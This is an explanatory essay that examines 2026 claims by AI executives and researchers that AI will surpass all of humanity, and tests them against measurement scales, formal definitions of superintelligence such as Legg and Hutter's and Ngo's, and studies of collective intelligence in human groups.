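# Comparing frontier AI with the intelligence of human civilisation: what the claims mean and how they can be tested

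## The claims and what they leave unspecified

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It takes in text, images or other data and returns text, code or actions on a computer. People have long compared AI with one person at one task, such as a chess champion. In 2026, several executives at companies that build frontier models, and some researchers, compared AI with every person alive or with all of humanity together. Others have compared a coming model with an older one and given a multiple, such as a hundred times.

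A *model* is a large file of numbers and the program that uses them to turn input into output. *Training* is the long computation that sets those numbers, and *running* a model means using them to answer a question or carry out a task. An *instance* is one running copy, and a company can run a great many at once. A *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

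*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI about as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all of them. Both terms are loosely defined. OpenAI defines AGI by "economically valuable work" alone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Superintelligence has no universally agreed technical threshold, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes, though several authors have proposed formal definitions.

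### What the speakers said

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made two forecasts at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript (World Economic Forum, 2026). He said that AI "smarter than any human" might exist by the end of 2026 and would exist no later than 2027, and that "probably by 2030 or 2031" AI "will be smarter than all of humanity collectively". Musk therefore distinguishes beating each person from beating everyone together, and puts about four years between them. Business Today (2026) printed the second forecast as "by 2030" and "all of humanity combined", but "collectively" suggests people acting together, while "combined" suggests a sum. On 22 November 2026 Musk wrote on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported the post without any criterion for the claim.

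Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that, "if we are right", data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everything outside them by the end of 2028. ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) has the full sentence. Outlook Business reports that in the same speech he described superintelligence as something that could run a major company better than any executive and do better research than top scientists. He repeated the data-centre claim in Washington on 11 March. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, paraphrased it as "cognitive capacity" inside data centres eclipsing "human capacity" outside them. The paraphrase is narrower than the New Delhi claim because it leaves out the capacity of laptops and phones outside data centres.

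Asked in September 2026 what superintelligence would be, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News the example of "some AI or massive cluster of AIs" that is smarter than "all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us" (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). He said this "would certainly count", but gave no date for it.

The largest multiple comes from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, in a post of 22 November 2026. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", in the words that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes. People have repeated the number as a prediction. In the post it describes a hypothetical system, and Wang put no year on it. (He was reacting to a claimed AI-assisted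 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Common Dreams described as unverified.)

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was far more explicit than any of them. He defined "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), summarising it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and mathematics. It has the tools of a remote worker and carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances, separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

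Later in the 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to picture the country as 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This is a thought experiment for a national security adviser, and its numbers are imprecise. The AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", yet the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each human one. Press reports then stated the claims more definitely. Lichtenberg reported Anthropic as warning that each AI cluster would have "the brainpower of 50 million Nobel prize winners". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's "strong belief" that the country will be here within a year or two, but Amodei had written that it could arrive that soon or considerably later.

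Some claims compare a model with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, rather than with humans. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* reports that in September 2024 Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, presented a successor called "GPT Next" that would raise performance by a factor of 100. According to the same article, OpenAI later explained that "GPT Next" was only a placeholder name. OODA Loop, working from a machine translation, quotes Nagasaki as saying that the model "will evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements". Neither account gives a unit. One guess is that he meant training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which has grown by very roughly a hundredfold from one GPT generation to the next.

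Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, names his units but uses two different ones. He wrote on X that training compute for frontier models has grown a trillionfold since 2010 and that "another thousand-fold growth in effective compute" should follow by the end of 2028. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so his "1000x the existing 1,000,000,000,000x" multiplies growth in two different quantities. If better algorithms supplied a factor of ten, for example, training compute would need to grow only a hundredfold to produce the thousandfold increase.

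### Five open choices

Testing such a claim requires specifying the AI system, the humans it is compared with (the reference group), the tasks, the conditions (time, money and tools), and how the system must compare with the reference group for the claim to be true. The table shows what each speaker specified.

| Speaker | System | Reference group | Tasks | Conditions | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
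| Musk | "AI" | All of humanity, "collectively" | Open | Open | Smarter |
| Altman | Whatever is inside data centres | Whatever is outside them | Open | Open | More than half the total |
| Tegmark | One AI or a cluster | All 8 billion people together | Open | Open | Smarter |
| Wang | A superintelligence | "Humans" | Every field | Open | 1,000 times |
| Amodei | Millions of fast instances of one model | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, at a computer | A remote worker's tools; hours to weeks | Smarter |
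| Nagasaki | A successor to GPT-4 | GPT-4, no humans | Open | Open | 100 times |

Even the filled cells can be read in several ways. For the system being compared, "AI" can mean one instance, all instances of one model, or everything running in every data centre. A company that doubles its servers can run twice as many instances without making any of them more capable, so a claim about the total can come true just because more servers were built. Amodei describes the single instance in detail, but he does not work out how much millions of them achieve together, and he compares his "country of geniuses" with other countries, never with humanity as a whole.

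The plural "humans" can make the reference group ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, defines it in a petition as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", CBS News reports. This could mean outperforming each human individually or all of them working as one team. The mathematician I. J. Good avoided the ambiguity in the 1960s by writing of "any man, however clever". Anyone comparing AI with humanity in 2031 also has to specify whether the humans may use AI themselves, because AI would then be on both sides of the comparison.

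Wang's "every field" does not fully specify which tasks he means, because in the same post he lists "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" as the gaps that remain. Experimentation is most of the work in much of science. Amodei describes a model that has no physical body but can direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer.

The conditions of a comparison get the least attention, but they can greatly affect the result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran inside one software layer, and 62.7% inside another. If the surrounding software can change a model's score that much, a comparison with humans should also state what tools, time and budget the humans had.

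A claim that AI is better than humans may mean that it is better on most tasks, on average or on every task. An AI that beats the best human team on nine tasks out of ten and fails the tenth completely is better on most tasks and may be better on average, but it is not better on every task. If the other nine tasks depend on the tenth, the average is a poor guide to how the two compare.

These gaps make it hard to tell whether two people disagree. In the September CBS News report, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Two months later Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. They may hold opposite views of the same systems, or they may have different tasks and a different relation in mind.

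### Two ways to fill each sentence

Musk's sentence could mean that all AI instances running in 2031 (the system) will complete more intellectual work in a year than all 8 billion people (the reference group). This reading compares total output on the mix of tasks that people now do for pay or study, with each side using whatever tools and money it has.

The claim could equally be about hard problems. The system is then a single AI, however many instances it uses internally, and the reference group is humanity, with its universities, companies and governments organised to work on one question. The tasks are individual research questions. Both sides get ten years and no help from the other, and the relation is that the AI answers every question better than humanity does.

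Neither version implies the other. If AI wrote most of the world's software and legal drafts but never found a new theory in physics, it would satisfy the output version but not the hard-problems version. If a single system could outdo organised humanity on any question, but cost so much to run that it could take only a few questions a year, it would satisfy the hard-problems version but not the output version.

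Altman's sentence could be about computation. On that reading, the system is every chip in the world's data centres, the reference group is every human brain, and the comparison involves no tasks. The condition is that the chips run at full load, and the relation is that they perform more FLOP/s in total than the brains, given an estimate of how many a brain performs.

The claim could also be about work. The system is then the set of AI models that those data centres can run at the end of 2028, and the reference group is everyone who does intellectual work. The tasks are the jobs they do, from a short email to a project of several months. The conditions are that the work is of equal quality and costs no more than it does today. The relation is that the models could do more of this work in a year than the people could.

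Here too, one version of the claim can be true while the other is false. The chips could exceed the brains in arithmetic while the models running on them still fail at month-long projects. Very efficient software could also do the work with far less arithmetic than brains need. Altman's own comparison with executives and scientists fits neither version well, because it compares one AI system with the best individual in a role, whereas both versions compare totals.

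### What a multiple needs

"Smarter" needs only an order. "1,000 times smarter" needs much more, and the kind of scale decides whether the phrase means anything.

An *ordinal* scale gives only order. The final places in a chess tournament, for example, show that the winner finished ahead of the runner-up, but not whether the margin was half a point or three.

On an *interval* scale, differences are also meaningful. The difference between 10 °C and 20 °C is the same as between 20 °C and 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. Ratios are not meaningful, because the zero point is chosen for convenience, such as the freezing point of water in Celsius. The ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

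A *ratio* scale has a true zero. On the kelvin scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature, the two readings are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5% higher. Replacing every value $x$ on an interval scale with $ax+b$ (where $a>0$) loses no information, while a ratio scale allows only $ax$. Multiplying two values by $a$ leaves their quotient unchanged because $a$ cancels, but adding $b$ to both generally changes it.

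Chess ratings show how easily a number invites the wrong arithmetic. In the Elo system, the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would therefore change no prediction, but it would change the ratio between a player rated 2,800 and one rated 1,400 from 2 to 1.58. A multiple can instead be calculated from the odds $E/(1-E)$, which equal $10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$. A lead of 1,200 points gives odds of 1,000 to 1, which could be described as "1,000 times better at chess". This would mean taking about 999 points from every 1,000 games against one particular opponent.

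IQ doesn't clarify Wang's claim either. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score describes a person's position relative to other people. A score a thousand times the average would be 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top scorer among 8 billion people should be between six and seven standard deviations above it.

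Altman gives no multiple, but his claim about a share of the world's intellectual capacity similarly assumes that such capacity can be added up. Not all quantities can be. Combining two equal glasses of water at 10 °C doubles the mass but leaves the temperature at 10 °C. Whether a group's intelligence behaves more like mass or temperature is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in human teams.

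Time, money, FLOP and counts of actions all have true zeros, so multiples of them are meaningful. Formosa Deportiva reports OpenAI's claim that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to do a job search that would take a person five hours, which would make it about 105 times faster at that task. According to Live Science, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than human solvers on ARC-AGI-3. Wang could make his number meaningful by saying which quantity it multiplies. A system 1,000 times faster than a researcher would finish ten years of work in under four days, while one that is 1,000 times cheaper might still take ten years. If a system solves a problem that no person would solve however long they worked, its speed can't be expressed as a multiple, because there is no human time to compare it with.

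## Formal definitions of intelligence beyond one person

Researchers have written definitions that are more exact than the executives' statements. The six below use reference groups ranging from nobody to all 8 billion people. None fully settles all five choices, and those closest to a comparison with a civilisation are the hardest to test.

### A score across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An *agent* is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or a market, and it returns observations and a numerical reward. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain it to the agent in words. The formal measure adds up the agent's results:

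$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
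- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple ones more weight by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these weights.

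A toy case with invented numbers shows how the sum works. The specialist plays perfect chess and presses buttons at random in any other environment. The generalist learns simple patterns quickly but loses every chess game. (A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits.)

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
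| Alternate between two buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.079. The generalist scores higher, at 0.9/8 + 0.8/32, or about 0.138. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program.

The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical one called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as observations arrive. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI doesn't get the highest score in every environment, but no other agent has a higher weighted average across environments.

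Nobody can build AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Knowing $K(\mu)$ requires proof that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Searching can therefore turn up shorter descriptions, but it isn't always possible to prove that one of them is the shortest.

A practical test has to use a sample of environments. The tester generates random programs, runs the agent in the environments they describe, and weights the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a prototype of this kind of test for artificial agents. One variant runs through the environments from the shortest program to the longest, so the tester must reset the agent's memory to stop it from learning the order. Testers can easily do this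 with software, but they can't reset the memory of a civilisation.

The formula fully specifies the tasks but does not restrict what kind of system can be measured. Any source of actions can be an agent, including a person at a keyboard, so one could in principle treat humanity as a single agent. The formula also puts no limit on computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They also doubt that people would score especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses.

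The reference machine causes a deeper problem. Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits while the two button games take 5 and 7. The specialist now scores about 0.27 and the generalist about 0.034, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed. A theorem shows that switching machines changes any $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, so the 8 bits saved on chess multiply its weight by 256.

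Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much the choice of machine can change an agent's score. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. If the chosen machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. When AIXI's first move is the losing one, this supposedly perfect agent scores close to zero. They also show that any computable rule, even "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

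Legg and Hutter recognised that rankings could change with the choice of reference machine. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly capable agents. Another option is to require that the machine be easy to translate into a standard one, but Leike and Hutter reply that someone must then choose the standard. The machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are contrived, as they acknowledge, so the proofs don't show that switching between sensible machines would change the ranking of a frontier model and a chess program. But nobody has shown that a close comparison between AI and humanity has an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

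The scale also rules out large multiples. Leike and Hutter put all scores between 0 and 1 and consider it natural to choose weights that give an agent acting at random a score of ½. With those weights, no agent can be even twice as intelligent as the random one, let alone 1,000 times.

### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could exceed human intelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

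Bostrom defines speed and quality superintelligence relative to one human mind. Collective superintelligence is a comparison with civilisation, because the existing systems it must outperform include companies, research fields and humanity itself. Bostrom uses "existing" to mean existing in the early twenty-first century. He notes that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so people of that era might have regarded today's humanity as close to superintelligent.

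Speed is the easiest of the three to test, because it only requires timing the AI and a person on a task they do equally well. We can infer little from the result about work that has to wait for physical processes, such as growing a crop.

Testing the collective form means comparing what whole organisations produce. AI has some advantages here. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system can be copied perfectly, including its memories, and that copies can directly share what each has learned. They add that running more instances doesn't make the individual model more intelligent, though it could supply the workers for a far more capable organisation. How much more capable that organisation would be depends on how the copies work together.

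Quality has no obvious unit. The best evidence for it would be a problem that an AI solves and people could not solve with any amount of time or staff. It is hard to establish that people could not solve a problem, because they may later succeed where they have so far failed.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" combines all three forms, since its members are fast, numerous and individually smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Bostrom argued that any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The distinction may therefore matter little over a long enough period, but it matters a great deal for a claim with a date, such as Musk's.

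### Time limits and group sizes

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) replaces the single threshold of AGI with a scale of time limits. A system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at exam papers and most office tasks. A one-day AGI would also have to beat them at reviewing scientific papers and negotiating business deals, a one-month AGI at founding a startup and writing an operating system, and a one-year AGI at nearly everything.

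Ngo adds group size to describe systems more capable than one person. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. This gives Musk's "all of humanity collectively" a specific number of people and a time limit.

The scale stops at one year because Ngo thinks longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, almost always divide into parts that people can do without knowing the whole. A commenter objected that learning a profession from scratch, such as surgery or higher mathematics, takes more than a year and doesn't divide this way. An AI that performed every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave people with work to do.

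Another objection is that experts bring years of prior study to a timed task. The physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has studied it for decades. Ngo replied that a question chosen to suit one expert's private knowledge is unfair, and that the proper task is the research itself, timed from the beginning. The same commenter argued that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the design work requires concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo accepted that AI would not master all such tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than one would otherwise think.

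The definition doesn't specify the AI's resources, the humans' tools, or how well the humans coordinate. Ngo suggests that a principled version would account for the fraction of the world's computing power a task needs, but he expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually need only a tiny fraction. If he is wrong about the hardest problems, a system could beat humanity on any one question and still be unable to work on many at once.

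Testers can run this comparison with small groups over short periods. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, already measures something close to the one-person case, although its time horizon is based on a particular set of tasks and a stated success rate. Nobody can have 8 billion people work on one question for a year, let alone repeat this for "most cognitive tasks". To judge whether an AI is superintelligent, testers would have to extrapolate from smaller groups, which requires knowing how performance changes with group size.

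### No predictable mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a definition that uses no scale. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent *efficient* relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

*Epistemic* efficiency concerns estimates. A superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if people could tell beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too high, it should have been able to use the same reasoning and correct the figure itself. In symbols, let $x$ be the true value, $\hat{x}$ the agent's estimate and $h$ everything that humans know about the matter. Efficiency then means

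$$\mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \hat{x}, h\,] = \hat{x}$$

In other words, someone who has both the estimate and all human knowledge can't improve on the estimate. Share prices are an everyday analogy. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% error in a large company's share price over the next month.

An agent is *instrumentally* efficient relative to you if its plan achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best plan you can think of. In chess, a modern program meets this condition relative to most people, so they should assume its strange moves are good. According to Arbital, an agent that is efficient in both senses, in every domain and relative to all of humanity, is "almost surely superintelligent".

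Companies fail this test. A share price often rises as soon as a company dismisses its chief executive or abandons a plan that many outsiders already knew was a mistake. Arbital uses such cases to argue that corporations are not superintelligences, even though they do things no individual could.

The definition specifies the reference group (all humans and their institutions), the tasks (every domain) and the relation (no predictable error). It leaves out time and cost. It also sets only a minimum. An agent that always matched humanity's best answer but never improved on it would meet the definition, so meeting it can't support a claim that AI is even slightly smarter than humanity, let alone 1,000 times smarter.

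A test can refute efficiency but can't prove it. Researchers could publish an AI's estimates, let anyone bet against them, and see whether anyone wins consistently. One consistent winner would show that the AI is not efficient in that domain. If there were none, the AI might still be inefficient, because someone who hasn't yet tried might find a pattern in its errors.

A commenter on Arbital doubted that the threshold matters much, because neither the economic value of AI nor its dangers change suddenly when it becomes better than people in every way. A reply defended the concept as an answer to the mistake of predicting that a very capable AI will fail in a way a human can easily see how to avoid. Both can be right, because a system can transform an economy long before it becomes efficient, which is when people should stop second-guessing it.

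### Ten years with the technology of 2010

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, published 12 June 2026 and later revised) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for 10 years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less.

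The group is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation. With 30,000 members, it would supply 300,000 person-years, while Ngo's standard is 8 billion person-years, about 27,000 times as many. The two standards may be closer in practice. Genewein and colleagues recruit the group from the whole human population and define its standard as the best result that any individual or any ideal number of people could achieve. If extra people stop helping on a single problem after a few tens of thousands, adding the rest of humanity changes little.

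The definition includes a date because better tools and textbooks keep increasing what humans can do, which would otherwise raise the standard every year. Without a date, a group of humans could even match any AI by building that AI and giving it the problem. In the paper's judgement, ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to do this.

The freeze solves the logical problem but makes a fair test difficult. Present-day experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. An AI trained on recent papers also has an advantage unrelated to intelligence. If it were asked to design a gene therapy, for example, it would know about CRISPR gene editing, which researchers first demonstrated in 2012. One could compare an AI with what research fields achieved between 2010 and 2020, but only if the AI had never seen those results.

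The speed requirement is also a problem. The same authors list "real time" among the fundamental limits of any superintelligence, because experiments on living things or societies can't be sped up unless a simulation can replace them. If a medical trial has to follow patients for 10 years, no system can finish it sooner. A system can therefore meet the definition only if such tasks fall outside "virtually all" or can be done by a different method.

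Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They note that this sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They reject the definition because its name wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking to a powerful AI's work, they would still have to direct that work towards results they find useful and worthwhile.

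That is an objection to the label more than to the comparison. The rejected version is close to Yudkowsky's efficiency, since both depend on whether humans can improve the AI's answer. It is also much easier to test, at least on one task at a time, because no one has to imagine a research field from 2010. Researchers can give some problems to the AI alone and others to the AI with a team of experts, then compare the results.

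### The gap between people as a unit

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The last is superintelligence, which the project, a forecasting group, defines by the distance between people. If $s$ is a score on some task, the AI must satisfy

$$\frac{s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{best}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}}} \geq 2$$

at virtually all cognitive tasks, where "best" means the best humans and "median" the median professional.

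An interval scale is enough for this, because moving the zero point or changing the unit does not change the fraction. If the median chess professional had a rating of 2,400 and the best player 2,800, the AI would need 3,600. It would then have odds of 100 to 1 in its favour against the best player, who would have odds of 10 to 1 in their favour against the median professional.

The definition still depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the median professional solves 40% of the problems on a test and the best human solves 80%. To beat the best human by twice that gap, the AI would have to solve 160%, which is impossible. Similarly, if the median professional needs 10 hours for a job and the best needs 4, subtracting twice the gap from the best time gives an impossible minus 8 hours. On a ratio scale, the best person is 2.5 times as fast as the median, so the AI would have to be 6.25 times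 as fast as the best person and finish in about 38 minutes. Anyone applying the definition has to choose a scale for each task, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

The definition compares AI with individuals, so a system could meet it without beating an organised group. The project's model is mainly about AI that automates AI research, and AI Futures Project calls the model's step from there to general abilities "very rough". Any date the model forecasts for superintelligence is therefore rough too. The definition is among the more practical of the six, because testers can measure the best person, the median professional and the AI on the same task.

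### Growth without a measure

Some philosophers have tried to argue about superintelligence without measuring intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people will design still better machines, which will do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He describes the end of this process as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Like the AI Futures Project, he uses a gap in intelligence as the unit, but his gap is much larger.

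He avoids the measurement problem by using a capacity *G* in place of intelligence. The argument assumes that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to build systems with more *G*, and that *G* correlates with other abilities people care about, such as scientific skill. If each generation of machines can then build a successor with 10% more *G*, the 73rd successor will have about 1,000 times as much as the first machine, and the other abilities will have risen too. The argument doesn't require *G* to be intelligence, or intelligence to be a single thing.

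After hearing Chalmers speak, a critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that he had not specified *G*, the abilities that go along with it, or how the two are related. Chalmers's argument is conditional and can be valid without specifying *G*. But the complaint is fair when it comes to forecasts, because nobody can check whether the conditions hold, or how fast the growth would be, without knowing what *G* is.

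In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". He argues that its growth assumptions lack support, including in the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the hypothesis requires intelligence to be measurable on a scale with a true zero.

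Whether progress counts as an explosion can depend on the quantity measured. If a chess program gains 100 rating points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by 1.78 each year and by about 316 over ten years.

In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what an intelligence explosion could mean. Genewein and colleagues describe his scenario of digital minds that live in a simulated world on ever faster computers. As the computers speed up, the minds may notice only that the world outside slows down. An outside observer would measure an enormous increase in their speed, even though they might think no better than before.

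### One uneven system under six definitions

A hypothetical AI solves mathematical problems that the whole profession could not solve in ten years. It beats most experts at other cognitive tasks that take a person up to a day. It fails at nearly every project that would take a person more than a month, and running many copies together doesn't help.

Definitions that require success at virtually every task exclude this system however good it becomes at mathematics. An average lets strong abilities offset weak ones, to a degree that depends on the method of averaging. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines scores for ten abilities using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, to penalise unevenness. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine abilities and 0.01 on the tenth gets 0.63, compared with 0.90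 for an ordinary average.

| Definition | Is the imagined AI superintelligent? | What decides it | Could anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict; the measure has no threshold | Its results in simple environments, and the reference machine | Only roughly, on a sample of environments |
| Speed, collective and quality (Bostrom) | Not in general; in quality, for mathematics only | It can't do everything a person can, and copies don't help | Speed, yes; the other two, in part |
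| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI (Ngo) | No; it is roughly a one-day AGI | It fails most tasks that take a month or a year | For small groups and short times |
| Efficiency relative to humanity (Arbital) | No | People can predict that its long plans will fail, and can make better ones | Yes, to refute it; no, to prove it |
| Tens of thousands of experts, 10 years, 2010 technology (Genewein and colleagues) | No, though it may beat such a group at mathematics | It fails many of the "virtually all" tasks | Not directly; past research gives a partial comparison |
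| Twice the gap between best and median (AI Futures Project) | No | It is below the median professional on long projects | Yes, for each task with a suitable scale |

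## What studies of human groups say about collective intelligence

Ngo's definition of superintelligence requires knowing how well 8 billion people would do together. Nobody can test that, but researchers have studied small groups, crowds, research fields and isolated societies. A civilisation's intelligence could be the sum of its members' abilities or roughly the ability of its best members. It could also depend mainly on institutions and records that outlast any one person.

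How well a group performs depends partly on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' efforts combine. When people stuff envelopes, their contributions add up. On a riddle, one person who sees the answer is enough, provided the others recognise that it is right. Climbers roped together move at the pace of the slowest. Steiner also argued that groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow, because coordination takes effort and some people try less hard in a group.

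### An IQ for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical method of factor analysis summarises such correlations with a few underlying variables, called factors. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in scores, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether groups have a general intelligence factor like the one found in individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. The first factor, which they called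 *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in one study and 44% in the other, more than twice as much as the next factor. In the first study, a group's *c* correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, while the members' average intelligence correlated with it at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

Across both studies, *c* was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its highest scorer (0.19). The correlation was higher (0.26) with the members' average score on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower *c*. If these results hold, a group's ability depends heavily on how its members work together, and is neither the sum of their abilities nor the ability of the best member.

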